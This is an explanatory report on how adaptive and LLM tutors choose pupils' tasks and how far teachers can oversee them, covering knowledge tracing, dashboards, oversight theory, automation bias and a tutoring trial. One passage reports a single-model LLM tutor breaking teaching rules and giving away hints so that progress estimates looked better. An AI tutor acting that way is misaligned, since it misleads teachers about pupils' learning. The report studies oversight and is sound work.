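# Teacher expertise and the oversight of AI tutors

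## How an adaptive tutor decides, and what the teacher sees

An adaptive tutor is software that chooses a pupil's next task, hint or explanation based on what the pupil has done so far. Schools have used such programs for decades, mostly in mathematics and reading, and researchers usually call them intelligent tutoring systems. Some newer ones, called LLM tutors, hold a written conversation with the pupil using a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

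i-Ready, one of the most common products in American schools, is a fair picture of the ordinary case. It began in 2011 as a diagnostic test, according to NEPC's *The Digital Delusion*, a critical account on the site of the National Education Policy Center in Colorado, and later grew into a program that also assigns the lessons. Pupils take the test and then spend about 90 minutes a week on personalised lessons, as WHQR's *Debate grows over classroom tech as Charlotte families question i-Ready* (2026) describes. The sequence of tasks that the software gives one pupil is that pupil's pathway, so a class of thirty may be on thirty pathways at once.

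The teacher in the room usually did not choose the students' pathways and cannot see how the software selected them. She may have no training in AI and, when the school is short-staffed, may not know the subject either. How much she needs to know to notice and correct a bad pathway depends first on how the software works and how much of that she can see.

### How widely schools use them

Curriculum Associates, which makes i-Ready, says it reaches more than 17 million students and a million educators. It also says that about a third of American students use the program, according to Chalkbeat's *Why is i-Ready a villain to some parents*. IXL, a competitor, reports more than 18 million students in its press release *Major Milestone* (2026). Khan Academy, a non-profit, reports 1.3 million for its classroom platform.

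But the number of pupils whose work an adaptive tutor steers must be well below the number with accounts, because many pupils with access never use it. NEPC reports that researchers at Georgia State University followed i-Ready for two years in a large Georgia district and found that only about 41% of the pupils who could have used it did. NSSA's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), a brief from a Stanford group that studies tutoring, cites a study of 181,000 pupils with access to a mathematics platform, in which 41% never logged on and 5% reached the recommended 30 minutes a week.

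The best international figures on chatbot use come from PISA, the OECD's survey of 15-year-olds. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46% of students in OECD countries use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. The question covered ChatGPT and similar tools, so much of this use probably happens outside products that let teachers see it. Among American school educators, 59% used AI tools last year, according to a Gallup report, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026). *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) finds that educators' use has held steady over the past year. Governments are still promoting AI in schools. The UK government's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* announced a programme in which up to eight companies would begin testing tutors in schools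 in summer 2026, and which could support 450,000 pupils a year.

### A learner model on paper

The classic design splits a tutor into parts. Kadir (2026), in *From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration*, lists an expert model, which holds the subject matter and solutions; a learner model, which keeps a running estimate of what the pupil knows; and a tutor model, which holds the rules for what to do next. In older, rule-based tutors, anyone with the files can inspect all of this. The rules are if-then statements (after two errors in a row, offer a hint), and the learner model is a small statistical model.

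Knowledge tracing is the updating of the learner model after each answer. The standard method, Bayesian knowledge tracing or BKT, goes back to Albert Corbett and John Anderson in 1994. As the survey *Knowledge Tracing* (2022) explains, it allows each skill only two states, unlearned and learned. The software cannot observe which state a pupil is in. It has only his answers, and these can mislead in both directions, since a pupil who knows the skill sometimes slips and a pupil who doesn't sometimes guesses right. So the method needs four numbers for each skill. Here they are with values for a pupil who is about to practise adding fractions:

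- L, the estimate that the pupil knows the skill, which starts at 0.30
- T, the learning rate, or the chance that a pupil who does not know the skill picks it up at one practice question: 0.10
- S, the slip rate, or the chance of a wrong answer from a pupil who knows the skill: 0.10
- G, the guess rate, or the chance of a right answer from a pupil who does not: 0.20

After each answer the software applies one of two formulas and then a learning step. *Deep Knowledge Tracing and Dynamic Student Classification for Knowledge Tracing* (2018) sets them out in this form:

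After a right answer: L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

After a wrong answer: L′ = L·S / [L·S + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

Learning step: new L = L′ + (1 − L′)T

If a hundred pupils answer a question on adding fractions, and thirty of them know how, 27 of those thirty get it right. The other seventy don't know how, but 14 of them guess right. So 27 of the 41 right answers, or 0.66, come from pupils who know the skill. The learning step adds a tenth of the remaining 0.34, which brings the estimate after one right answer to 0.69.

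The mastery threshold is the estimate at which the software treats a skill as learned and moves the pupil on. With a threshold of 0.95, a run of right answers goes like this:

| Right answers in a row | Estimate with guess rate 0.20 | Estimate with guess rate 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.98 (moves on) | 0.89 |
| 4 | | 0.95 (moves on) |

In the middle column, the pupil moves on after three questions. In the right-hand column, the same pupil gives the same answers, but a higher guess rate makes each right answer weaker evidence, so he needs a fourth question and then only just passes the threshold, at 0.951. The teacher can see that he has finished, but not whether the guess rate was 0.20 or 0.40.

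A wrong setting can move pupils on before they have learned the skill. If multiple-choice questions have so few plausible options that a pupil who knows nothing gets 40% of them right, but the software is still set to 0.20, that pupil has about a one in sixteen chance of guessing the first three correctly and moving on. In a class of thirty where 21 can't yet add fractions, that is one or two children. The software can also easily hold back a pupil who has learned the skill. If the pupil in the middle column gets his second question wrong, the estimate falls from 0.69 to about 0.30, and he needs three more right answers in a row, even if he only mistyped.

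Teachers hardly ever choose these numbers. Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues, in *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery*, had a computer try every combination of the four and keep the one that best fitted the past answers of pupils on Rori, a mathematics tutor that runs over WhatsApp in several African countries. They capped guess and slip at 0.3 because without a cap the fitting can settle on values that make no sense. Specialists disagree about where to set the cap. According to the course notes *KT Learning Lab 1*, Corbett and Anderson wanted guess below 0.3 and slip below 0.1, while later researchers accept anything under 0.5. The 0.40 in the table is acceptable only under the later rule.

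The threshold is a convention too. Early work on BKT used 0.95, and Zhang and colleagues list systems and studies that use 0.8, 0.9 or a separate figure for each topic. In their own data, 0.98 was associated with better work in the next lesson. At 0.90, the pupil in the middle column would have moved on after two questions. *BEAGLE* (2026), which simulates learners, applies the label "mastered" from 0.7 upwards, a level the same pupil very nearly reaches with a single answer. Many large platforms instead count right answers in a row or take the success rate over the last few attempts. These methods are easy to understand, but a success rate ignores the order of the answers. A pupil who alternates between right and wrong for six questions gets the same rate as one who gets three wrong and then three right, although the second has much more plausibly learned something.

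Standard BKT also assumes that one skill has no influence on another and that pupils never forget, according to *Sparse Binary Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2025). Some versions, including *StanBKT* (2026), add a forgetting rate. Without one, a pupil who reached 0.98 on fractions in October and hasn't worked on them since is still at 0.98 in March, when an experienced teacher would expect some forgetting.

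BKT is still about as transparent as such software gets. Using the four numbers and the pupil's answers, anyone with a calculator can check why the tutor moved a pupil on. Zhang and colleagues say that BKT predicts pupils' next answers less accurately than newer methods, but that developers keep it in live tutors because people can interpret it and teachers can use its estimates.

### Neural networks and language models

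Many of the newer methods replace the four numbers with a neural network. The best known, deep knowledge tracing, processes a pupil's answers in order, across all skills, and after each one updates a long list of numbers called the network's hidden state. From that list it computes the chance that the pupil will get a given question right. *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) compares where the models keep their estimate of knowledge. BKT has one variable per skill and treats the skills as independent, while deep knowledge tracing spreads the estimate through the hidden state and learns the relations between skills from the training data.

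That is a real gain, because success with equivalent fractions should help predict success in adding them. But no single number in the list stands for "can add fractions". An engineer with access can print every weight, or change one answer in a pupil's history and see how the forecast changes, which is a decent way to probe the model. She can't redo the sum on paper and point to the step that moved the pupil on. The teacher may notice no difference, since a forecast of 0.95 can fill the same bar whichever kind of model produced it.

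The simplest LLM tutors have no separate learner model. The developer writes standing instructions (be patient, don't give the answer away), the software adds the problem and the conversation so far, and the language model writes the next reply. Writing the reply also determines whether the pupil gets a hint, an explanation or the whole solution. Kadir calls such tutors black boxes because their teaching decisions are implicit and hard to audit. In one respect they are more open than a neural learner model, because a teacher can read every word the pupil read, in plain English. She can judge what the tutor wrote, but the transcript doesn't reliably show why the tutor wrote it.

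In an alternative design by Kadir, fixed rules and a BKT learner model choose each action, a language model puts it into words, and the system logs the decision. He compared this design with a single language model that did everything, in 2,400 runs with simulated pupils. The single model followed the teaching rules, such as giving no hint before a first attempt, 62% of the time, compared with 100% for the design with fixed rules. It also gave more hints, 6.8 per dialogue compared with 0.44. However, the pupils' BKT estimates rose more with the single model, by 0.70 compared with 0.40.

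That last result should worry anyone who relies on a progress screen, because the tutor that gave more away produced better-looking numbers. The pupils were simulated and the language model, GPT-4o mini, was small and is now old, so we can infer little about a real classroom in 2026 from the sizes of these differences. The mechanism is plausible even without them, because BKT counts right answers. Unless the designers treat a heavily helped answer as wrong, BKT will credit the pupil with the tutor's work.

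Products in schools often combine the types. Khan Academy, for example, offers its LLM tutor, Khanmigo, alongside a large bank of ordinary exercises. *One Click Away* reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where pupils used the two together in their daily remedial mathematics sessions. Khanmigo was on a setting meant to coach pupils rather than give them answers.

### What reaches the teacher

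Most of what a teacher learns about all this comes from a dashboard, a screen showing the software's summary of pupils' progress. According to Education Next (2025), such platforms give teachers detailed reports, often skill by skill, with guidance from an algorithm on where each pupil needs the most help. A teacher might see that eleven pupils have finished adding fractions and four are stuck, with a suggestion to take those four aside. The dashboard doesn't show the guess rate or the reason for the suggestion.

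The teacher may not see the pupils' answers either. Schools Beyond Screens DC, a group campaigning against the i-Ready contract, complains in *Why DC Should Not Renew i-Ready* that teachers cannot view the questions that pupils got wrong. i-Ready's maker told WHQR that the program's purpose is to support teachers. If the complaint is accurate, it is more serious than any hidden parameter. A mathematics teacher can do very little with a guess rate, but if she sees that a boy wrote 1/3 + 1/4 = 2/7, she can tell at once, without knowing anything about AI, that he is adding the numerators and denominators separately.

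A teacher can overrule an estimate without understanding it, and most products give her some means of doing so. These are the common ones:

- She can assign topics. The software then picks the questions within the topic. Companies are adding to this control: Carter (2026), in *Partnering with Khan Academy on building AI tools for classrooms*, announces practice materials under teachers' control, built with Google's Gemini model.
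- She can move a pupil, back to a skill that the software treats as learned or past one where he is stuck. This is the plainest kind of override, a teacher's decision to replace what the software chose or wrote, though having the button says nothing about how often anyone presses it.
- She can set limits, for instance on minutes per week or on the number of hints, or choose a mode in which an LLM tutor withholds full solutions.
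- She can read the chat logs of an LLM tutor, usually afterwards. Thirty pupils who send twenty messages each leave her 600 messages, plus the replies.
- She can switch the tool off, at least for the afternoon.

Someone other than the teacher normally decides whether to stop using an AI tutor permanently, so a teacher may have to use a program she distrusts or lose one she likes. Robbins (2026), in *School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments*, reports that New Mexico required an AI reading program called Amira and that the Santa Fe and Los Alamos school districts refused to use it because of concerns about pupils' privacy. Merod (2026), in *A summer of AI bans in schools*, reports that public concern about AI in schools is growing and that some districts want more resources to use it safely.

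These controls mostly act on the software's output. They usually don't let the teacher change the guess rate or how the learner model updates, so if the model is wrong about a whole class, she has to correct it one pupil at a time.

### Oversight, and three kinds of non-specialist

Oversight means monitoring a system with the knowledge and the power to correct it. Keeping pupils at work on the system is a different job, although the two look much the same to an observer. If a boy stops typing and looks out of the window, and the teacher gets him working again, she has supervised his behaviour. This is worth doing, because pupils left alone with these programs often do very little, but she could do it without noticing that the software was teaching him something false.

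Suppose the dashboard shows that a student has mastered adding fractions. His teacher doubts this, so she writes 1/3 + 1/4 on a piece of paper. He answers 2/7, and she sends him back to the skill. To oversee the tutor in this way, she had to suspect that the dashboard was wrong, recognise the student's mistake and know what to do about it, and the software had to let her move him.

People who write about tutoring use "oversight" more loosely. NSSA describes a model in which the pupil works with the AI while a human tutor "oversees, guides, and intervenes when prompted". In two trials that the NSSA brief classes under this model, the human part consisted of check-ins and motivation, which this report would call supervision of behaviour. Intervening only "when prompted" may also be inadequate, because the tutor then relies on the pupil or the software to notice a problem, and a pupil who is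 confidently wrong won't ask for help.

"Non-specialist" is just as ambiguous, because a supervising adult can lack training in AI, in the subject or in teaching, and these gaps have different effects.

Take an experienced mathematics teacher who has never heard of a learner model. She is a non-specialist in AI. She will catch the 2/7 if she sees it. What she may not know is that three lucky answers can earn a tick, or that the tick may never expire, so she has less reason to go looking. Hers is probably the most common case. A survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology found that 85% of American teachers used AI in the 2024-25 school year but that only about half had received any training or information about it from their school, as GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) reports. (The 85% is well above Gallup's 59% for a later year, most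 likely because the surveys asked different questions.)

A physical education teacher who covers a mathematics class for a term can manage the students and tell when a child is only pretending to be stuck. But he is a non-specialist in mathematics, so when the LLM tutor explains why a negative times a negative is positive, he can't tell a sound explanation from a fluent but bad one, and reading the chat log won't help him much.

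A classroom assistant with an engineering degree but no teaching qualification sees straight away that 2/7 is wrong. But she may not recognise it as a common misconception, or know whether this pupil now needs another hint, an easier question or ten minutes with a drawing of a pizza. She is therefore badly placed to judge the tutor's choice.

One person can be all three. Schools that are short of staff are the most likely to put such a person in charge of a class working on laptops. In OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, around four in ten students attend schools whose principals say that a lack of teachers hinders instruction, and about a quarter attend schools whose principals say the same of inadequate or poorly qualified teachers. Principals were also more worried than in 2022 about the training of assisting staff. These are principals' opinions, not counts of how many adults supervise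 software in a subject they never studied.

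## Theory: what oversight requires and which knowledge it takes

Knowledge is only part of what a supervising adult needs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and sets out four conditions a person must meet to do that. The overseer must know enough about the situation to recognise the risk and what would avert it. She must also have the power to change the outcome, be able to stay attentive and carry out her decisions, and want to do the job properly. The paper's examples include factory robots and software that sorts university applications, but the conditions apply fairly easily to a classroom.

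### Thirty pupils on thirty pathways

In a fifty-minute lesson with thirty pupils, a teacher who did nothing except check pathways would have 100 seconds for each pupil.

What a teacher can know in the time she has depends on whether the information reaches her, whether she notices it and whether she interprets it correctly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates these three conditions. The product may hide wrong answers, or show a revealing one as a single line among several hundred. A teacher who doesn't know the subject may read that line and not see why it matters. Training in AI would do little to solve these problems.

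A teacher may have less power to change the outcome than she appears to. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference. Suppose she moves a pupil past a unit. The change holds for that afternoon, but the software keeps its old estimate of the pupil and assigns the unit again on Monday.

Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, whose attention wanders because the job is dull. A teacher fails to watch the AI tutor's pathways because too much else needs attention, such as a laptop with a flat battery, two boys arguing or a pupil who needs the toilet.

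Oversight requires the will to act, which reporting requirements may weaken even though most teachers want their pupils to learn. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who have to file a report after each override may let a bad output stand if they can't easily justify overruling it. A school could accidentally create the same reluctance by sending the head teacher a weekly count of units completed. Moving a pupil back to an earlier unit would then make the teacher's figures worse, while leaving him where he is would do her no visible harm.

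Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the context. A wasted afternoon on fractions is much less serious than a missed tumour, so a school can reasonably accept looser oversight than a hospital. But a pupil who wastes one afternoon a week loses nearly forty in a school year. If a teacher is responsible for preventing this but lacks the means, the result is what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of human control.

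### In the loop or on the loop

People often describe a person with such duties as "in the loop". Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the phrase covers two roles, which they distinguish by cause and effect. When a person is in the loop, the process can't produce a decision without her. When she is on the loop, the process runs without her by default, but she can stop it or change what it produces.

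A small design change can move a teacher from being in the loop to being on the loop. She is in the loop if an LLM tutor drafts a message and waits for her approval, and on the loop if it sends the message after thirty seconds unless she objects. An ordinary adaptive tutor also puts her on the loop, because it shows the next question whether or not she is looking.

Baum and Laux don't think that requiring a person to approve every decision is necessarily the safer arrangement. Someone who clicks "approve" every time without judging anything is in the loop but oversees nothing. They define an overseer as a person on the loop who is also prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene. Approving every decision works less well when there are many of them. If thirty pupils each answer one question a minute, the teacher would have to approve thirty next questions a minute. *Data Governance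 for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of every decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, and one that turns into rubber-stamping under pressure. *Should There be a Teacher In-the-Loop?* (2026), a study of AI-personalised tasks in middle school, concludes that putting teachers in the loop makes monitoring possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Baum and Laux also divide on-the-loop roles by timing. In synchronous oversight, the teacher can step in before an output takes effect, for instance by watching a live dashboard. In asynchronous oversight, she responds afterwards, for instance by reading the logs on Friday and changing what happens the next week. In anticipatory oversight, she sets limits beforehand, such as a cap on hints, and revises them once she sees how they work. Reviewing tomorrow's pathways tonight is still synchronous despite the delay, because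 the tasks haven't reached the pupils. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, class university tutors' review of an AI assistant's past conversations as asynchronous.

The taxonomy separately classifies arrangements by where the overseer's judgement comes from. In what Baum and Laux call a complementary arrangement, she could have reached the same judgement without the system. In a hybrid one, the system's way of representing things has become part of how she thinks. Their example is an intensive care doctor whose long experience with a warning system has reshaped her sense of which patients are in danger, so that it partly shapes how she sees a patient even when she overrules it.

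Something similar could happen to a teacher who has grouped her pupils by dashboard colour for three years and now thinks of a child as "a yellow". For schools, this probably matters more than whether she is in or on the loop. An override based on the same dashboard as the original decision is hardly an independent check. She could make an independent check by giving the pupil a sum on paper.

*Humanwashing* (2026) objects to the whole vocabulary of humans "in" or "on" the loop because it tells readers little about what the human does. That complaint is fair to make about the slogan, but it is weaker against the definitions from Baum and Laux, because anyone who applies them has to work out what would happen if the human did nothing. A school could usefully ask a vendor that question.

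Even with good definitions, oversight is difficult because the same teacher often assigns the topic, which the software needs to run, and then has to judge how the software handles it. Baum and Laux warn that people are poorly placed to criticise a process they are running. They suggest having someone else review the overall patterns, or designing the system to show the teacher where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

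### Why checking can get worse as the software improves

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own check would have found it wrong. It can mean following bad advice, or missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited by Gan and Gan (2026) in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, found that experts show the bias too and that training and instructions had not prevented it.

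Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational to turn to other tasks when a system is reliable, so it would be wrong to blame laziness when teachers check less. If 98 of every 100 suggestions are sound, a teacher who checks them all spends nearly all that effort confirming sound suggestions while pupils wait for help. But after a long run without bad consequences, she learns to stop checking altogether.

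The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about operators in industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave operators to watch the system and take over when it fails. But watching gives operators no practice, so their skills fade, and they then need those skills when something unusual has gone wrong. Even a highly motivated person also can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log is a weak way to hold their attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

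Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators would lack the skills of the first, who had run the plant by hand before it was automated. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

Later evidence from medicine and aviation fits this account. Gan and Gan describe a study by Budzyń and colleagues of clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. After the AI was introduced, the detection rate in colonoscopies done without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in patients or in effort may explain some of the fall. In simulator tests, airline pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires.

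Gan and Gan add a mathematical model of why a sensible organisation might let this happen. The better an automatic checker is, the less extra human skill adds while the checker works, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their illustration, an organisation with a very good checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works and 21.5% when it first fails. With a weaker checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. These numbers come from assumptions, not from any real workplace, but they illustrate how a better checker can leave an organisation less able to catch errors when the checker fails.

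In a school, the skill at risk is working out from a pupil's answers what he has misunderstood. If software marks every exercise, the teacher gets less practice at this, and someone who started teaching with the software may never have had much. The comparison with a plant operator is limited, though, because most teachers still explain things to a class, talk to pupils and read some of their written work, rather than watching a display where little happens. We also can't estimate from the colonoscopy figures how much skill a mathematics teacher would lose.

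Gan and Gan distinguish between people who have lost the skill, people who defer to the machine, and people who haven't followed the situation. A teacher back from a week's illness may only be out of touch, and half an hour with the exercise books would fix that. Deference needs a different remedy. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case before they decide seems to make them less likely to defer to the machine's answer, although they like the system less. A teacher could do this without new software by writing down which pupils she thinks are stuck before she opens the dashboard.

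### Five kinds of knowledge

Education researchers have long argued about what teachers need to know, mostly without machines in mind. Shulman (1986), in *Those Who Understand*, described California's 1875 examination for elementary school teachers, which gave 50 of its 1,000 points to the theory and practice of teaching and nearly all the rest to subject matter. By the 1980s, many American states instead judged teachers on skills such as planning and classroom management, and hardly mentioned subject matter.

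Shulman thought both approaches missed what he called pedagogical content knowledge, the knowledge of a subject needed to teach it. It includes good examples and explanations, what makes a topic hard, pupils' misconceptions and how to correct them. He wanted an examination that could distinguish a biology teacher from someone who only has a biology degree. He also expected teachers to know the available materials, including software, and when to use or avoid each one. His longer 1987 list, which the bibliography *CIRS* summarises, has seven categories, including knowledge of learners.

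Punya Mishra and Matthew Koehler added technology in 2006. In their framework, TPACK, teaching well with technology takes more than separate knowledge of the technology, the subject and how to teach. *Practitioner Voices Summit* (2026) applies the framework to a teacher deciding whether to assign an LLM homework helper. She has to weigh what the tool can do, how to keep pupils thinking for themselves, how her own pupils seek help, and what the district allows. *The Status Quo and Future of AI-TPACK for Mathematics Teacher Education Students* (2025) describes a further version that includes AI in the technological knowledge and combines this with knowledge of the subject and of teaching.

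These frameworks tend not to distinguish between knowing how to use a tool and knowing how it makes decisions, a distinction that oversight requires. *Thinking in Graphs with CoMAP* (2026) reproduces part of Intelligent-TPACK, a questionnaire in which teachers rate their own knowledge. Most statements on the scales for technology and for teaching with it concern choosing tools, using them and interpreting their messages. A teacher could truthfully agree with "I know how to execute some tasks with AI-based tools" without ever having heard of a guess rate.

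For overseeing an adaptive tutor, then, it helps to separate knowledge of the subject, of teaching it, of the pupils, of operating the tool and of how the tool decides. Suppose Amina, who is twelve, has spent a week on one unit about adding fractions. Most of her classmates needed two days. Her progress bar hovers around the middle, and any of these faults could be the cause:

- The software marks right answers wrong. Amina types 14/24 for 1/3 + 1/4, which is correct, but the answer key accepts only 7/12. Knowledge of the subject is enough to see that she can add fractions.
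- Amina types 2/7, and the software keeps giving her similar questions with the same hint about common denominators. Someone who knows how to teach fractions will see that a tenth repetition is unlikely to help, and might ask her whether 2/7 is more or less than 1/3. It is less, so she has added something and ended up with a smaller number.
- Amina added fractions on paper without trouble in the autumn, but she is still learning English and this unit consists of word problems. A teacher who knows Amina will think of this quickly.
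- Somebody set the unit to repeat until a pupil gets every question right. A teacher who knows how to operate the tool will check the settings.
- The unit alternates typed questions with drag-and-drop ones, and dragging doesn't work on Amina's tablet. She gets every typed question right and every other one wrong, while the learner model counts both as the same skill. With the guess rate of 0.20 and the other values in the earlier worked example, her estimate rises to about 0.7, falls to about 0.3 and never reaches 0.95. A teacher who knows how the tool decides can tell that no amount of further practice will get her out.

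Another way to sort these faults is by the standard part of the tutor each belongs to. The repeated hint belongs to the tutor model and the broken dragging to the interface, which *Making Evidence Actionable in Adaptive Learning Closing the Diagnostic Pedagogical Loop* (2025) treats as a separate part. An engineer needs to know which part is at fault to repair the product, but the teacher can help Amina without knowing this.

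A teacher who knows the subject and how to teach it would probably find most of these faults by sitting next to Amina for five minutes. She would also find the broken dragging, because she'd see it fail. Knowing how the tool decides would mainly help her realize that the week on one unit was suspicious, and that other pupils with the same tablet were probably stuck too.

That knowledge matters more when the software moves a pupil on too early after a few lucky guesses, because nothing on the screen then prompts anyone to sit with him.

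### Can a teacher oversee what she does not understand?

A more sweeping view is that a teacher who doesn't understand the system can't oversee it at all, however well she knows fractions or Amina. The argument goes like this:

1. An adaptive tutor makes teaching decisions.
2. To oversee a decision, a person must be able to tell when it is wrong.
3. To tell when it is wrong, she must understand how the system reached it.
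4. The teacher does not understand how the system reaches its decisions.
5. Therefore she cannot oversee them.

Candace Thille founded the Open Learning Initiative at Carnegie Mellon University, which helped bring adaptive courses into American colleges. In a 2017 interview with EdSurge, she argued that a college that buys adaptive software hands over its core business process, which her years in management consulting had taught her never to do. A lecturer who uses a textbook still decides how to teach from it, whereas adaptive software estimates what the student knows and can choose what comes next by itself. She added that designers choose what goes into the software's model and how much weight it gets, and that each choice can introduce bias. She had earlier described many of the products to The Chronicle of Higher Education as "crude".

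Thille had built some of this software herself and wasn't against it. At Carnegie Mellon, her team modelled what students knew and showed the result to the lecturer, who decided what to do. Products have changed a lot since 2017, but her point about who makes the decision applies at least as well to an LLM tutor, which also writes the explanation.

Her complaint was about companies that keep their models closed and the colleges that let them. Secrecy is only one reason premise 4 might be true. A teacher may also lack the training to follow a published model, and even engineers can't work through a neural network's reasoning by hand. An essay on eLiterate, a blog about educational technology, argues that learning analytics are only as useful as their users' statistical literacy allows. If so, disclosing how the models work would help researchers and inspectors a good deal but most teachers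 only a little.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and Bainbridge offers some support for it. When an operator disagrees with a computer, he can find where their reasoning differs only if the computer uses methods, and works at a speed, that he can follow. And if the computer was installed because it judges better than he does, it is unclear why anyone should prefer his judgement. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task".

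Yet people competently supervise much that they can't explain. A head teacher can recognise a bad lesson without knowing what her colleague was thinking. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, but they knew the dose, what it usually did and who shouldn't take it. Shulman, who compared teaching materials to a doctor's drugs, wanted teachers to know much the same things about their materials. Sterz and colleagues likewise say that an overseer doesn't need to know everything about the situation, as long as she knows enough to achieve her aim.

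Bainbridge thought that an operator could not check in real time whether a computer was following its rules, but could still judge whether its decisions were acceptable. A teacher is in a better position than the operator because she can question the pupil. If the software treats adding fractions as learned, she can test that with three questions on paper, without knowing how the software made its estimate.

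Dale Johnson, who managed adaptive courses at Arizona State University, gave a similar answer to the worry that adaptive software is a black box in EDUCAUSE Review's *Opening the Black Box of Adaptivity*. He found that many of the products he had worked with were simpler than their marketing suggested. Often a wrong answer just led to a remedial page that the developers had linked to it by hand. He wrote that what really mattered was that the software worked for the students. He reported that they came to class better prepared and did better on tests, though he gave no figures.

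Johnson did not want to rely on results alone, so he insisted that teaching staff be able to see and check the concept chart, a map of which topics lead to which, and possibly change it. In one introductory biology course, the first instructor, who had taught it for 30 years, had the chart run from biomes, the large ecological regions, down to DNA. A year later a second instructor insisted on the reverse, and the team had to restructure the whole course. The two instructors needed to see the chart and know biology to have that disagreement, but they didn't need to know any statistics.

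So premise 3 is too strong. A teacher who knows the subject and can see the pupil's work can judge most of an AI tutor's individual decisions without understanding the algorithm. Faults are harder to detect when each output looks fine on its own.

### Faults that look normal

Suppose Daniel, in Amina's class, could finish the fractions unit in three days, but the software gives him eleven days of easy questions. He gets nearly all of them right, his progress bar moves up every day, and if the teacher tests him on paper, he passes. Each output is acceptable, but Daniel loses eight days he could have spent learning something else. The teacher can't see how he would have done on a faster pathway.

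Bainbridge noticed a similar problem in industrial plants, where automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. An AI tutor can hide the difficulties of a pupil like Daniel in the same way, by giving him easier questions whenever he struggles. His success rate may stay at 80% for months while the work gets steadily easier. A teacher who knows the curriculum can still catch this if she ignores the success rate and compares his questions with what a twelve-year-old should be doing by March.

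Checking results also works badly when the check isn't independent. If a school judged i-Ready's lessons only by i-Ready's own diagnostic test, and both were based on the same mistaken idea of what it means to understand fractions, good scores would appear to confirm that idea.

A single classroom can have too few pupils for a teacher to detect bias in the software. Suppose the software needlessly holds back 10% of pupils on some unit, but 15% of those who are still learning English. In a class with six such pupils, it would hold back 0.9 of them on average instead of 0.6. No teacher could notice that difference. Across 500 such classes, it would hold back 450 of these pupils instead of 300, and an analyst with the combined records could easily find the difference.

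Gaube and colleagues assign this kind of monitoring to a separate layer of oversight, in which developers or others look at the system's behaviour across many decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that people who review only aggregate performance notice harm to individuals late. But a teacher can't replace this layer, even if she understands the algorithm perfectly, because six pupils are too few to show the pattern. Someone at the company or the district has to hold the records for all 500 classes and have a reason to examine them.

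## Randomised trials in which AI drafts and a person decides

Some AI systems draft messages or worksheets that reach pupils only after a person has seen and accepted them. That person is in the loop, in Baum and Laux's sense. Researchers have run randomised trials of this arrangement with expert mathematics tutors in the UK, less experienced online tutors in the United States, and classroom teachers in Turkey.

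In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to different arrangements by lot, so if pupils do better under one arrangement, it is very likely the cause. These three trials can show whether AI and a person together help pupils, but not what the person adds, because none of them included a group of pupils who got the AI's drafts unchecked.

### Expert tutors who check every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes the trial with the most skilled supervisors. Eedi is a mathematics platform that hundreds of British secondary schools use, and LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini model with extra training in tutoring. For seven weeks in May and June 2025, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools took part during their usual weekly hour on Eedi.

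Eedi sets short units of multiple-choice questions. A pupil who got the first question in a unit wrong received help before trying again. For 91 pupils, the help was a pre-written hint about the wrong option they had picked. The other 74 chatted with a tutor. For each chat, the platform decided at random whether the tutor would write the messages or check LearnLM's drafts. The pupil's screen looked the same in both cases.

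LearnLM's prompt contained the question, the pupil's wrong answer, an explanation of the misconception behind it, and instructions to ask questions that would help the pupil find his own mistake without revealing the answer. Tutors could approve a draft, edit it or write a new one, and had to keep revising until they would be happy to send the message as their own. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers with long experience.

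| After the help, pupils who | Pre-written hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM checked by a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| got the same question right at the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| got at least one later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best test of learning, because the pupil meets a new topic and has no help yet. Pupils did 5.5 percentage points better on this measure after a chat with LearnLM and a tutor than after a chat with a tutor alone. But the 95% credible interval runs from –1.4 to +12.4, which means that, under the team's statistical model, there is a 95% chance that the true difference lies in that range. The team estimates a 93.6% probability that the LearnLM chats were better. The result is promising, but it comes from 74 pupils, and the organisations that made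 the model and the platform also ran the trial.

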